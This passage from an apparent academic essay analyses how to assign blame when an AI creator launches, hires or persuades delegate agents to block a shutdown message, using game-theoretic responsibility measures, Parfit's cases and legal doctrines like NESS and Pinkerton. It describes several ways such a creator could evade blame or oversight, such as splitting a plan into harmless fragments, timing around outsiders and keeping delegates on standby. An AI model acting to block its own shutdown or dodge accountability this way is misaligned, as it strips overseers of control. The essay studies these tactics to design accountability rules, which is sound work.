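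In simpler problems such as bankruptcy, where each party has a claim on a fixed sum, parties can't gain by splitting or merging if the sum is divided in proportion to their claims. Knudsen and Østerdal cite Hervé Moulin's survey of results that characterise proportional division using conditions like theirs. If a creditor owed $100 divides the debt between two names owed $50 each, the two together receive what one would have received. Proportional division requires claims that add up when an agent splits, and the responsibilities of divided delegates do not. Computing power does add up, but blame in proportion to computing power would fall mostly on the largest agent involved, even if it only forwarded one message.

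Research on false names uses a similar idea. Aziz and Paterson describe a model by Makoto Yokoo and colleagues in which each player has a set of skills, and a group's value depends on its skills, not on its number of names. A player can divide its skills among several names but gains no new skills by doing so. The model fits delegates poorly because the skill that matters for blame is the ability to prevent the outcome. A creator that builds five delegates able to refuse has created five new such abilities.

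### Leaving the blame undivided

The judge could also stop dividing blame. The owner of the broken bottle could recover the full $100 from Suzy under the tort principle of *joint and several liability*. A defendant who pays in full may then try to recover part of the payment from the others, and bears the loss if they cannot pay. Friedenberg and Halpern think it more reasonable to suppose that the law considers other things besides blameworthiness when it imposes penalties than to conclude that each defendant is fully blameworthy. They suggest that degrees of blame matter again when the defendants divide the payment among themselves.

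The judge would follow the same two stages here, first charging the creator for the whole outcome, then using the Owen value or its nested form only if the creator and its delegates had to divide a cost among themselves. Splitting work among delegates would no longer affect the creator's charge, even if an outsider could have caused the outcome alone. In that case, the creator and the outsider would each be charged 1 for the whole outcome, for a total of 2.

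That total breaks the efficiency axiom, which requires the charges to add up to 1. In tort law, the payments have to be reconciled because the injured party must not collect twice. But a rule that forbids an AI to exceed a certain level of blame involves no payments, so it doesn't need the axiom. David Cooper's comparison of a group's wrongdoing to the flavour of a stew gives another reason to do without efficiency. If five delegates each perform a harmless-looking fragment of a plan and the harm lies in the combination, there may be no fact about how much of the blame each fragment deserves. Cooper concluded that there may sometimes be no individual to blame for what a group did. That seems wrong when the group has a creator, because the creator chose the combination.

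The drawback of undivided liability is that a party can be held fully liable for a small contribution. Friedenberg and Halpern describe it as applying to parties who are "sufficiently responsible", and note that deciding when courts should impose it is complicated. Without some threshold, a creator that launched a bookkeeping delegate would be liable for everything an outsider did with the accounts. Dividing blame makes this kind of mistake less serious because a marginal contributor receives only a small share, so a judge who does not divide blame has to be more careful about whom to charge.

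Charging the creator in full does not excuse a delegate that could have refused. When the total blame is fixed, blaming a delegate reduces somebody else's share, which is why five divided delegates could take five-sixths of the blame in the last section. Without a fixed total, the judge can assess each delegate separately. If the delegates are divided and never fail, any one of them could have saved the message by refusing, so each has a blameworthiness of 1 if it understood this and would have lost nothing by refusing. If they are redundant, no single refusal would have helped. They are then to blame as a group if they could have coordinated, and joint liability would make each liable for the whole outcome. Excusing delegates because the creator is charged would give a delegate that could refuse less reason to do so.

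### Designing delegates so that only one agent is responsible

Another approach is to keep the method of assigning responsibility but restrict what a creator may build, so that two agents are never responsible for the same outcome. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove that this is a severe restriction. They represent a decision as a tree in which agents move in turn and know all the earlier moves. They use Baier and colleagues' strategic backward sense of responsibility, in which an agent is responsible if it could at some point have guaranteed a different result. Responsibility is *diffused* if more than one agent is responsible. For example, if Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed it and Congress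 could have overridden the veto.

Naumov and Tao call an agent a *dictator* if it can force any of the possible results from the start. They prove that a two-agent decision process without diffusion of responsibility must have a dictator. With more agents, such a process must be an *elected dictatorship*, meaning that every course of events reaches a point where one agent can force any result. The converse does not hold, because Congress is a dictator in the example, able to reject a bill or override a veto, yet responsibility is still diffused.

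A creator with one delegate that can refuse cannot force the message to be blocked, and the delegate has no power unless the creator launches it. Neither is a dictator, so the first theorem implies diffusion. If the delegate blocks the message, both are indeed responsible.

The second theorem has a stronger consequence when the creator could have kept the message safe by launching nothing. The creator is then responsible for every blocked message, so avoiding diffusion requires that no delegate ever be responsible for one. A delegate with a dictator's power could block the message and share the responsibility, so only the creator can ever have that power. Since some agent must have it on every path, the creator can force the message to be blocked whatever its delegates do. Banning diffusion would therefore make responsibility simpler to assign but remove a safeguard, because delegates could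 not stop the creator by refusing.

An elected dictatorship can also place responsibility on the wrong agent. Suppose the creator must give the decision to one of two delegates, each of which could block the message or let it through. If the creator chooses the one it knows will block the message, only that delegate is responsible in Naumov and Tao's sense, because the creator could not have guaranteed that the other would let it through. Responsibility is not diffused, but the creator escapes it despite having determined the outcome. The creator's plan would still have a high degree of blameworthiness, because choosing the other delegate would have made the outcome much less likely.

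The theorems cover only decisions in which agents take turns with full information and chance plays no part. Naumov and Tao note that a majority vote by paper ballot avoids diffusion without a dictator. Several redundant delegates that act simultaneously also avoid it. None of these delegates could have guaranteed that the message would arrive, so only the creator is responsible.

Having no agent responsible is as much of a problem as having too many agents responsible. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of a prisoner on death row who will be spared only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. If both refuse, neither is responsible, because neither could have saved the prisoner alone. This remains true if they decide in turn. The creator and a sufficient outsider are in the same position, since the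 message arrives only if both hold back. The paper also reports an earlier result by Naumov and Tao that, with full information, the processes free of responsibility gaps are exactly the elected dictatorships.

Even checking a design for diffusion or gaps is difficult. Jiang and Naumov study processes in which each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and a logical formula specifies which combinations of actions are forbidden. They prove that testing for diffusion is complete for the class Π₂, which is at least as hard as NP, and that testing for gaps is complete for Π₃, one level higher. A judge who uses declared unions has far less to check, because the work grows with the number of unions instead of the number of agents. With one outsider, the quotient game has only four groups to evaluate, however many delegates the creator has.

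## Which agents belong in the group that is charged

A judge who blames a creator for everything its group brought about must know which agents are in the group. If the judge leaves out a delegate, the creator can again escape blame by delegating, and if the judge includes an unrelated agent, the creator is blamed for something it had no part in. Philosophers have faced the same problem in explaining why it is wrong to join in a harm that would have happened without you.

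### Parfit's smallest group

In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him. Parfit counts an act as harming someone only if the person would otherwise have been better off, so neither shooter harms the victim, because the other's shot would have killed him anyway. It would be absurd to conclude that neither murderer acts wrongly. Parfit therefore adds that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

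As it stands, this principle does not limit who belongs to the set. The victim would have lived if X and Y had both held their fire, but he would also have lived if X, Y and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently. Parfit answers that the people who together harm someone are the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This excludes Astaire, because X and Y could have prevented the death without him acting differently.

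In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks a victim into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save another person's life, but only in a way that kills the victim immediately and painlessly, and Y goes ahead because the victim is about to die anyway. The smallest group is now X alone, because if X had not used the poison, Y would not have acted as he did and the victim would have lived. Parfit calls X the real murderer, although Y killed the man. A creator whose delegates act only because it launched them is in X's position.

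The rule doesn't always pick out one group. Parfit imagines a hundred trapped miners who will live if four people stand on a platform, and five people do so. The rescue would have failed if any two had stayed away, so the rule picks out ten different pairs rather than all five rescuers. Parfit's answer to such cases is that someone who believes a group of rescuers is already big enough has no moral reason to join it. That is sensible for rescues, but a matching rule for harms would excuse any creator that expected others to block the message anyway.

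Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objects that Parfit relies on a questionable notion of collective responsibility and assumes that responsibility for each act in a set can easily be derived from the set's total effects. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, doubts that the smallest group harms anyone by Parfit's own standard. Parfit compares the case in which X and Y both shoot with one in which nobody does. But if X and Y had not both fired, perhaps one of them still would have, and the victim would still have died. Petersson argues that anyone who thinks X's shot was wrong should look for the reason in the shot itself, which started a process that would kill the victim unless something else killed him first.

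Petersson's objection is weaker when applied to a creator. It is unclear what Y would have done in the imagined alternative, because X doesn't decide whether Y shoots. But a creator decides on all its launches, and launching nothing was a real option.

Parfit later gave up the appeal to groups. In *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, he argues that the effects of single acts are enough to explain these cases. One of his reasons is that it is hard to say who is in the group. Some people act just as the others do but have no effect, so a definition must count only those whose acts have real effects, which brings us back to single acts. But *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* (2018) describes the smallest-group proposal as a popular strategy and names Neil Feit as a recent defender.

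### Minimal groups in formal models

Formal accounts of responsibility use the same device. Baier and colleagues require a responsible group to be minimal, and they give an agent a share of responsibility above 0 only if it belongs to at least one such group.

In one of their examples, four bystanders reach a car accident one after another, and each of the three victims needs a helper to survive. The first bystander helps, but the other three would not have helped no matter what. Any two of those three could have saved everyone, so each has a share of 1/3, and the first bystander has none. If the fourth bystander would have helped had the third done so, the third could have saved everyone alone. The third's share then rises to 2/3, and the second and fourth have 1/6 each. Like X with the poison, the third bystander answers for someone else's conduct because that conduct depended on the third's.

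Requiring a minimal group excludes unneeded members such as Fred Astaire, but it isn't enough for a judge to identify the creator's delegates. The following table lists the minimal groups that could have saved the shutdown message when a creator launches five delegates that never fail.

| Arrangement | Minimal groups that could have saved the message |
|---|---|
| Redundant delegates | The creator; all five delegates |
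| Divided delegates | The creator; any one delegate |
| Redundant delegates and a sufficient outsider | The creator and the outsider; all five delegates and the outsider |
| Divided delegates and a sufficient outsider | The creator and the outsider; any one delegate and the outsider |

If the delegates are divided, one delegate alone is a minimal group, so a judge who stops at the first such group could charge only that delegate. The creator never appears in a minimal group with its own delegates, because if the creator holds back, the delegates don't need to. But it does appear with the outsider, an agent it may never have dealt with. Minimal groups identify the agents whose conduct would have had to change to prevent the outcome, but the judge needs to know who carried out the creator's plan.

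Minimality excludes only agents that could not have made a difference, so it also admits the company that supplies the delegates' electricity. The company could have saved the message on its own by cutting the power, which makes it a minimal group by itself.

### Four tests of membership

A judge could instead decide directly whether the creator should answer for what another agent did. Membership in this sense does not mean that the other agent is at fault. Y did nothing wrong in the case of the poison, but X still answers for the death. There are four plausible tests:

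- *Origin*: did the creator build or launch the agent?
- *Dependence*: would the agent have acted otherwise if the creator had not carried out its plan?
- *Shared plan*: does the agent know the creator's plan and act in order to carry it out?
- *Control*: could the creator direct the agent or stop it?

We can try these tests on a delegate the creator built, an existing agent it hired for the task, an agent it persuaded by argument to block the message, and a stranger that blocks the message for its own reasons.

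| Test | Built delegate | Hired agent | Persuaded agent | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dependence | Yes | Yes, unless someone else would have hired it for the same task | Yes, unless it would have reached the same view anyway | No |
| Shared plan | Only if it knows the plan | Only if it knows the plan | Usually | No, even if it has the same aim |
| Control | Usually, at least before launch | Usually, while the job lasts | No | Usually not |

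The easiest test to apply is whether the AI created the agent, because launch records may settle it. But the test is also easy to evade, because an AI with money or computing time to offer can hire existing agents instead of creating new ones.

The shared-plan test has some support in moral philosophy. *Overdetermination and Obligation* argues against Parfit that, when a person's act makes no difference by itself, whether the act is permissible depends on the intentions of those who act. The test may be a good way to judge the delegates, but it is a poor way to decide what the creator must answer for, because a careful creator could divide its plan into harmless-looking fragments and tell each delegate nothing about the rest. None of the delegates would share the plan, so under the test the creator would have no group to answer for.

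The control test excludes the persuaded agent, and a judge must assess control before launch, as with the effort of coordinating. The test can also wrongly include a stranger, because a creator that runs the network might be able to cut off the stranger's access. The creator may have a duty to do that, but failing to stop a stranger is more like leaving a damaged cable unrepaired than like carrying out a plan through delegates.

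The dependence test gives the most useful results. It includes agents the AI built, hired or persuaded, and excludes strangers. Including persuaded agents is the most debatable part, because they considered an argument and could have rejected it. But charging the AI doesn't excuse the agents it persuaded, and if the test left them out, a persuasive AI could easily avoid the charge by persuading other agents instead of building delegates.

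The choice of test greatly affects the size of the charge. Suppose all four agents act and each has an independent 0.5 chance of blocking the message, so the probability that at least one of them blocks it is 0.938. The charge is how much this probability would fall if the agents in the creator's group had not acted and the rest had acted as before.

| Agents in the creator's group | Test that selects them | Chance of blocking without them | Charge |
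|---|---|---|---|
| Built delegate | Origin | 0.875 | 0.063 |
| Built delegate and hired agent | Control | 0.750 | 0.188 |
| Built delegate, hired agent and persuaded agent | Dependence | 0.500 | 0.438 |
| All four | None | 0 | 0.938 |

The plan's degree of blameworthiness is also 0.438, and calculating it doesn't require a list of members. When the judge imagines the creator without its plan, agents whose conduct depends on the plan act differently, while the stranger's conduct doesn't change.

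The comparison has to include how the creator forms its group, through launches, hirings and arguments. Basu (2020), in *The Samaritan's Curse*, doubts that members are morally responsible for a group's bad conduct when none of them could have changed it alone. But Basu thinks we could hold two players each responsible if they had deliberately formed a group to play a game, and forming the group would then have to be part of the game.

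The dependence test still includes some agents that have little to do with the creator. A rival company might notice the delegates, copy the idea and block the message with its own system. The rival would have acted differently without the creator's plan, and so would the outsider that misuses a bookkeeping delegate's accounts. The test therefore needs a limit based on what the creator could foresee.

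### When outsiders would have caused the outcome anyway

In the example with four agents, the stranger's presence halves the blameworthiness of the creator's plan, which would otherwise have been 0.875. More generally, suppose the creator's plan blocks the message with probability *p*, and outsiders would independently have blocked it with probability *q*. The plan raises the probability of the outcome from *q* to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), a difference of *p*(1 − *q*). If the plan is certain to work, the difference is 1 − *q*.

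Outsiders that might cause the same outcome can therefore lower a creator's blameworthiness. In an earlier example, an outsider's 90% chance of blocking the message cut the creator's blameworthiness to about 0.1. Twenty outsiders with only an independent 0.1 chance each would cut it to 0.12. A creator that can choose its timing could wait until other agents are likely to act. Two creators that are each certain the other will succeed both have a blameworthiness of 0, just as neither X nor Y harms the man they shoot.

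The creator loses some of this protection if the judge starts the comparison early enough. Suppose the creator first persuades an outsider to block the message, so that the outsider is 90% likely to do so, and then launches delegates that never fail. The creator's blameworthiness is 0.1 if the judge counts only the launches, but 1 if the judge also counts the persuasion. Parfit uses similar reasoning about two killers who agree in advance that both will shoot. When they agree, neither would have gone ahead without the other, so by agreeing each makes it likely that the other will shoot. If we treat two colluding creators in the same way, each has a blameworthiness of 1.

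The remaining agents are outsiders whose conduct the creator did not influence. Ignoring them in every case would be a mistake, because an act is sometimes justified by the fact that its outcome was inevitable. Y, for example, was right to save a life at the expense of a man who had only minutes to live. A repaired measure should charge a creator that uses an outsider's conduct to escape blame, without condemning Y.

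### Actual causes and fixed outsiders

One possible fix is to check afterwards who actually blocked the message. If the delegates blocked it first, they caused the outcome, whatever the outsider would have done a moment later. But if the outsider blocked it first, the creator escapes blame. Baier and colleagues object to letting timing decide responsibility. In their view, if two assassins shoot someone simultaneously, each unaware of the other, both are responsible even if the laws of physics determine whose bullet arrives first.

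A creator could also take advantage of the rule by ordering a delegate to act only if the outsider fails. If the outsider succeeds 90% of the time, the delegate causes the outcome only 10% of the time, so the expected charge is again 0.1, even though the creator has made sure that the message will never arrive.

Describing the outcome in more detail doesn't solve the problem. Petersson discusses a proposal, developed by the philosopher David Lewis, that an act can cause an event by affecting how or when it happens. On this view, if Y shoots a poisoned man, Y causes the death because the man would otherwise have died later and differently. But a breeze that slightly deflected the bullet could also count as a cause. Likewise, anyone whose network traffic delayed the block by a microsecond would be a cause of the message's failure.

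A judge could instead hold the outsiders' acts fixed, but must then choose which acts to assume. If the judge uses what the outsiders actually did, the charge is 0 if an outsider blocked the message and 1 if none did, and the average is still 1 − *q*. If the judge assumes the outsiders did nothing, the charge is 1, as desired, when the outsider was sufficient by itself. But when the plan needed the outsider's help, this assumption makes the plan fail and the charge 0, even if the creator knew that the help was certain.

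*Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* uses *dodging* to mean avoiding responsibility by appealing to this kind of calculation. In one example, an agent throws a stone at a window without knowing whether someone else has already thrown one. The paper holds the agent fully responsible because the throw might have made the difference. It allows probabilities for natural events but generally not for other agents' choices, on the grounds that they have free will.

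Under the simplest measure in that paper, a plan that is certain to block the message would score 1 if the other threat to the message was an outsider who was 90% likely to act, but only 0.1 if it was a damaged cable with a 90% chance of failing. This difference is hard to defend. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a torturer who imperceptibly increases the pain of people already suffering from natural causes. Parfit thinks the torturer acts wrongly, and asks how it could matter whether someone produces bad effects jointly with other agents or with nature.

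### What the plan was enough to bring about

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the *NESS test*, under which an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. The set consists of conditions that were actually present and were together enough for the outcome, and the act is necessary if the rest of the set would not have been enough. The test does not depend on what would have happened otherwise. Halpern considers Wright's work perhaps the closest in the legal literature to the causal models described earlier.

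X's shot passes the test because it was enough by itself to kill the man. Each of the 100 fishermen who overfish also passes, because any ten of them are enough to destroy the stock and nine are not. Fred Astaire fails because any set of conditions that killed the victim would still have done so without Astaire's dancing.

Mu and Najib adapt the test to strategies. An agent is responsible if it belongs to a group whose strategies guarantee the outcome whatever everyone else does, and the other members' strategies alone would not guarantee it. This test can put the creator and its delegates in the same group, but a minimal preventing group never includes both. The smallest group that guarantees the outcome is the creator with all five delegates if they are divided, or with any one of them if they are redundant. An outsider whose strategy was sufficient alone forms a separate group, and an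 outsider joins the creator's group only if the plan needed its help.

Judging strategies instead of acts also covers the delegate on standby. The creator's and delegate's strategies together guarantee that the message is blocked, even if the outsider usually blocks it first and leaves the delegate with nothing to do.

A judge could turn this idea into a number in two ways. One is to use the value that Mu and Najib assign to a group, which is the probability of the outcome that its strategies guarantee. The other is to estimate in advance how likely the plan is to be a necessary element of some sufficient set. This estimate resembles the second of the two differences that Beckers adds together, but applied to a whole plan instead of a single action.

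The next table compares both numbers with the plan's blameworthiness, assuming that the delegates never fail, launching nothing is free, and no other agent or fault threatens the message.

| Situation | Plan's blameworthiness | Guaranteed by the plan alone | Chance of passing the NESS test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan is sufficient, and so is an outsider that acts with probability 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
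| The plan needs the help of an outsider that acts with probability 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Any two of three contributions are enough, and two outsiders are certain to act | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| An outsider misuses a bookkeeping delegate's accounts with probability 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |
| A stranger blocks the message with probability 0.9, and the plan is unrelated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figure for what the plan guarantees by itself works well when an outsider was also sufficient, but it misses plans that rely on outside help. Taking the higher of the first two figures would fix that, but the result would still be 0 when any two of three contributions are enough. In that case the creator, like a fisherman, has too little influence to cause the outcome alone, and too many others are acting for its restraint to prevent it. Only the NESS figure is high in all three cases where the creator's plan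 helps to block the message, and it remains low for the bookkeeping delegate and 0 for the stranger.

In these figures, the plan counts as enough even if an outsider acts first. This would be too broad as an account of causation, since X's poison would count as a cause of death even when Y shot the victim before the poison worked. It suits a charge better, because a creator shouldn't benefit from being slightly slower than an outsider. Parfit's 1988 draft supports this on the view that blame depends on what people intended and tried to do, not on what they happened to cause. If two men independently shoot the same victim, both have attempted murder, and Parfit sees no injustice in punishing each as severely as a successful murderer. Parfit also denies that blame is a fixed quantity to be shared out, so the outsider's guilt does not reduce the creator's.

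The NESS figure alone is too harsh on Y, however. It is 1 because Y's act was enough to kill the victim, even though Y also saved a life. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's cost factor can correct this. If letting the other person die would have had a cost of 90% of *N*, Y's charge is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. A creator that launched delegates only to block the message would have lost nothing of value by not launching them, provided the rule does not count the creator's own shutdown as a cost, so its charge stays at 1. Petersson takes a compatible view of a killer whose shot also saves someone. The shot is right if no better option is available, but its tendency to kill still counts against it and would make it wrong if the killer could have saved the person without the shot.

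Not everyone accepts that passing the NESS test makes an agent morally responsible. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012), Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees use the test in a theory that also requires agency and an opportunity to act otherwise. They conclude that people who deplete a shared resource cannot excuse themselves by saying that their contribution had no noticeable effect. Basu disagrees, giving an example in which 100 villagers throw their garbage into two ponds, and the fish in a pond die if two or more people use it. Half the villagers use each pond, so no single villager can save any fish, and Basu does not think any of them acts immorally.

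Basu would nevertheless have the village ban dumping in one of the ponds. Once people obey the ban, dumping in that pond becomes wrong, although it was not wrong before. Basu calls this *conferred morality*. The designers of a rule for AI systems could likewise charge a creator for any plan that passes the NESS test, without first settling whether the creator would have been to blame if there had been no rule.

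The test also depends on knowledge that the creator may lack. Suppose an outsider was waiting for the bookkeeping delegate's accounts and was certain to misuse them. An observer who knew this would put the chance of the plan passing the NESS test at 1, while a creator that didn't know about the outsider might put it at 0.001. Braham and van Hees require that an agent assigned a positive probability to what the others actually did. An AI that assigns a small probability to almost everything would meet that condition for almost any outcome.

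## What the creator should have foreseen its delegates would do

Both the degree of blameworthiness and the NESS figure depend on probabilities, so a judge must decide whose to use. If the judge used facts that came to light afterwards, a creator would be blamed for the actions of an outsider that had secretly been waiting for the accounts kept by the creator's bookkeeping delegate. That blame couldn't guide anyone's decisions, because the creator could not have found any sign of the danger before the launch. If the judge used the creator's own beliefs instead, an AI could reduce its blame by being optimistic about its delegates. The usual answer is to blame an agent for the outcomes it should have foreseen.

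Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give two examples in which they would not judge a person by the probabilities that person assigned. In the first, a driver who has had several bottles of beer sincerely believes that an accident is unlikely, then runs over a pedestrian. In the second, a doctor prescribes a drug in the honest belief that it is harmless, and a patient with a heart condition dies. The doctor had been sent literature that warned about such patients, but was too lazy to read it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the probabilities the doctor would have assigned after reading it.

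The judge corrects the probabilities in the epistemic state but does not change the blameworthiness formula. If the doctor estimated the risk of death at 0.001, but it was 0.3 according to the literature, and an equally cheap drug carried no risk, the doctor's blameworthiness rises from 0.001 to 0.3. Sometimes the judge must also add a causal model that the agent never considered, such as one in which delegates doing harmless work together congest a network.

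The driver had the relevant evidence and drew the wrong conclusion from it, while the doctor lacked evidence that was easy to get. A standard for creators has to cover both failings. It should still excuse a doctor whose drug had a side effect that nobody had discovered.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* sets a stricter standard for an AI that can either decide a case or flag it for a human. Under this standard, an AI that gets a case wrong without flagging it is partly responsible even if the human would have made the same mistake, because the AI should always consider that asking might help. The standard is easy to apply, but it is closer to a duty to ask than a test of what the AI could have foreseen.

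### Twenty unlikely contributions

A joint outcome can be foreseeable even when no single delegate's contribution to it is. Suppose the shutdown message will go out on one of ten channels, chosen at random, and a creator launches twenty delegates that each block one channel, so each has a 0.1 chance of blocking the message. If the delegates pick their channels independently at random, the probability that at least one blocks the message is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.878. If they are perfect copies that all pick the same channel, the probability is still 0.1. If the creator assigns two delegates to every channel, the message is certain to be blocked.

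The creator may be right that each delegate will probably do no harm. But to foresee the joint outcome, it also has to know how the delegates' choices are related and how many of them it takes to produce that outcome.

Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, compare ways of combining the contributions of several decisions. They favour 1 − ∏(1 − *rᵢ*), where *rᵢ* is the contribution of decision *i*. They prove that no other rule satisfies four conditions: the result is linear in each contribution, it ignores who made which decision and when, contributions of 0 don't affect it, and any contribution of 1 makes it 1. For twenty contributions of 0.1, their rule gives 0.878, while taking the maximum gives 0.1. The first figure is the one for independent delegates and the second is the one for perfect copies, so a judge who picks a rule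 for its formal properties also assumes something about how alike the delegates are. Calculating the probability of the joint outcome directly is safer.

Harm can also be foreseeable before anyone has seen an example of it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each of a small set of test queries is to produce a harmful output, even if none has yet done so. The highest of these probabilities grow regularly with the number of queries, so the researchers can extrapolate to larger sets. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the queries in actual use resemble those in the test, as the method assumes, a creator can't defend itself merely by showing that its delegates passed a few hundred trials.

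### How alike the delegates are

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a simple model in which partly alike agents all produce the same result with probability ρ and otherwise act independently. The table applies this model to twenty delegates that each contribute with probability 0.1.

| Delegates needed | Independent (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.5 | Perfect copies (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
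| 1 | 0.878 | 0.489 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.323 | 0.212 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.072 | 0.100 |
| 20 | almost 0 | 0.050 | 0.100 |

Similarity among delegates makes a harmful outcome less probable if any one of them could cause it, because they tend to succeed on the same occasions, but more probable if it takes many of them, because they tend to act together. To be cautious, a creator that doesn't know how similar its delegates are should therefore assume they differ if any one could do the harm, and that they are alike if the harm takes most of them.

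A single figure for how alike the delegates are may not be enough either. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) divides each agent's probability of failure into an independent part and a part from a shared cause that affects every agent at once. If half of each delegate's 0.1 probability of contributing comes from a shared cause, the chance that at least one contributes is 0.678, compared with 0.489 in the table. Yet the correlation between any two delegates is about the same, at 0.47 in this model and 0.50 in the table's.

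*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives a similar example with three components that each succeed 60% of the time. All three succeed together 39% of the time in one set of components and 33% in another, even though each component and each pair succeeds equally often in both sets. In data from four agents, adding the results for groups of three to those for pairs narrowed the range of possible joint success rates by 86%. A creator that plans to run its delegates together should therefore test them as a group.

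Bhardwaj and colleagues also measured how often agents fail on the same tasks. In 18,000 trials, one agent handed its work to another. When both were instances of the same model, both failed in 90% of the trials where either did. Some of this overlap could come from the first agent passing on bad work. But two instances of the model shared about 84% of their failures in another design, which required two of three workers to succeed. Using a different model for one agent weakened the association between failures, but choosing one from a different vendor had no further reliable effect.

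Other studies suggest that a creator can't tell from labels how alike its delegates are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. These results concern mistakes on tests and may not apply to deliberate interference with a message, but they are a good reason to measure delegates' behaviour before assuming it varies.

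### Delegates that choose freely

Some views of responsibility would excuse the creator no matter how accurately it predicted what its delegates would do. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argue that a person's free, deliberate and informed act usually breaks the causal chain between an earlier act and the harm. If someone leaves a gun on a table and another person decides to commit murder with it, the killer's decision is normally treated as the cause of the death.

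Burgess (2026) takes a similar position on AI in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*. Under the paper's "Downstream Principle", an agent that makes its own decisions is responsible for what it accepts and does, just as a catcher decides whether to catch a ball. Burgess adds that a person would not be responsible for their clone. But Burgess also holds an agent's owner ultimately responsible for it, and allows that negligent operation could change how blame is divided.

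The principle is reasonable for blaming delegates, but it doesn't show that the creator is innocent. A free choice can still be predictable. If a creator knows that 90% of delegates of a certain kind will decide to block the message, launching one raises the probability of the outcome by 0.9, whether the delegate deliberates or follows a fixed rule. The killer was already free to choose before anyone left the gun on the table. The creator's delegates, by contrast, make their choices only because the creator launched them, and it may have selected them for the choices they were likely to make.

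Jobst Heitzig and Sarah Hiller draw nearly the opposite conclusion from free will in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*. Since they don't accept predictions of free choices as an excuse, they treat those choices as *ambiguity*, meaning a list of possibilities without probabilities. They propose four measures:

- *Guaranteed likelihood*, used earlier for the five launches, is the increase in the outcome's probability if everything uncertain goes as well as possible.
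- *Worst case* is the increase in the lowest probability that the agent could secure if everything uncertain went as badly as possible.
- *Risk* is the most by which the choice might fall short of the best one, considering each possibility separately.
- *Negligence* is the risk of the choice minus the smallest risk the agent could have taken.

Applied to creators, the measures give these results:

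| What the creator does | Guaranteed likelihood | Worst case | Risk | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launches delegates that never fail | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Launches one delegate that may refuse | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Launches delegates that never fail, when an outsider might block the message later anyway | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Launches a bookkeeping delegate, whose accounts an outsider might misuse | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

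Of Heitzig and Hiller's four measures of responsibility, only the one based on guaranteed likelihood excuses a creator because its delegate was free to act otherwise. They discuss a group that orders a member to act, where the member may refuse but would not act without the order. They think it fits intuition better to hold the group responsible too, as the other three measures do.

However, the bookkeeping delegate gets the same scores as the delegate that may refuse, because without probabilities a remote misuse counts as much as a likely one. Heitzig and Hiller leave it to whoever builds the model to include only possibilities that the agent could reasonably believe in, so the builder must decide whether each possibility is foreseeable, yes or no, before the calculation starts. A creator usually has better evidence about its own delegates than about strangers, and a judge has no good reason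 to ignore it. One compromise is to use probabilities for delegates but not accept predictions about outsiders as an excuse.

### The *Pinkerton* rule

American criminal law can hold people responsible for the free choices of their partners. Daniel Pinkerton and his brother Walter conspired to break the tax laws, and Walter committed liquor-tax offences, some of them while Daniel was in prison. In *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld Daniel's conviction for those offences. Under the Pinkerton rule, a conspirator is guilty of a partner's crime if the crime furthered the conspiracy, fell within its scope and was reasonably foreseeable.

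Critics mainly object that the rule convicts people of serious, intentional crimes because they should have foreseen them, which is close to a negligence standard. The Model Penal Code, an influential proposal for reforming American criminal law, rejected the rule, partly out of concern that a minor member of a large conspiracy could be guilty of thousands of offences that the member knew nothing about and did not influence. In *United States v. Alvarez* (1985), a federal appeals court upheld the murder convictions of drug dealers who had not fired a shot, but it limited this use of the rule to conspirators who had more than a minor role and knew at least some of the circumstances that led to the killing.

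The objection about minor members has little force against blaming a creator, which chose the members and gave them their tasks, but much more against blaming one delegate for what the others did. The objection about negligence remains, because a creator may foresee an outcome without wanting it. The blameworthiness formula at least isn't all-or-nothing like a criminal conviction, since it assigns blame of at most 0.1 for an outcome with a foreseeable probability of 0.1.

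*Pinkerton* also requires an agreement, so on its own it would not cover a creator whose delegates know nothing of the plan. Someone judging AI systems could keep the scope and foreseeability requirements but, instead of requiring an agreement, ask whether the delegates' conduct depended on the plan.

### Choosing not to find out

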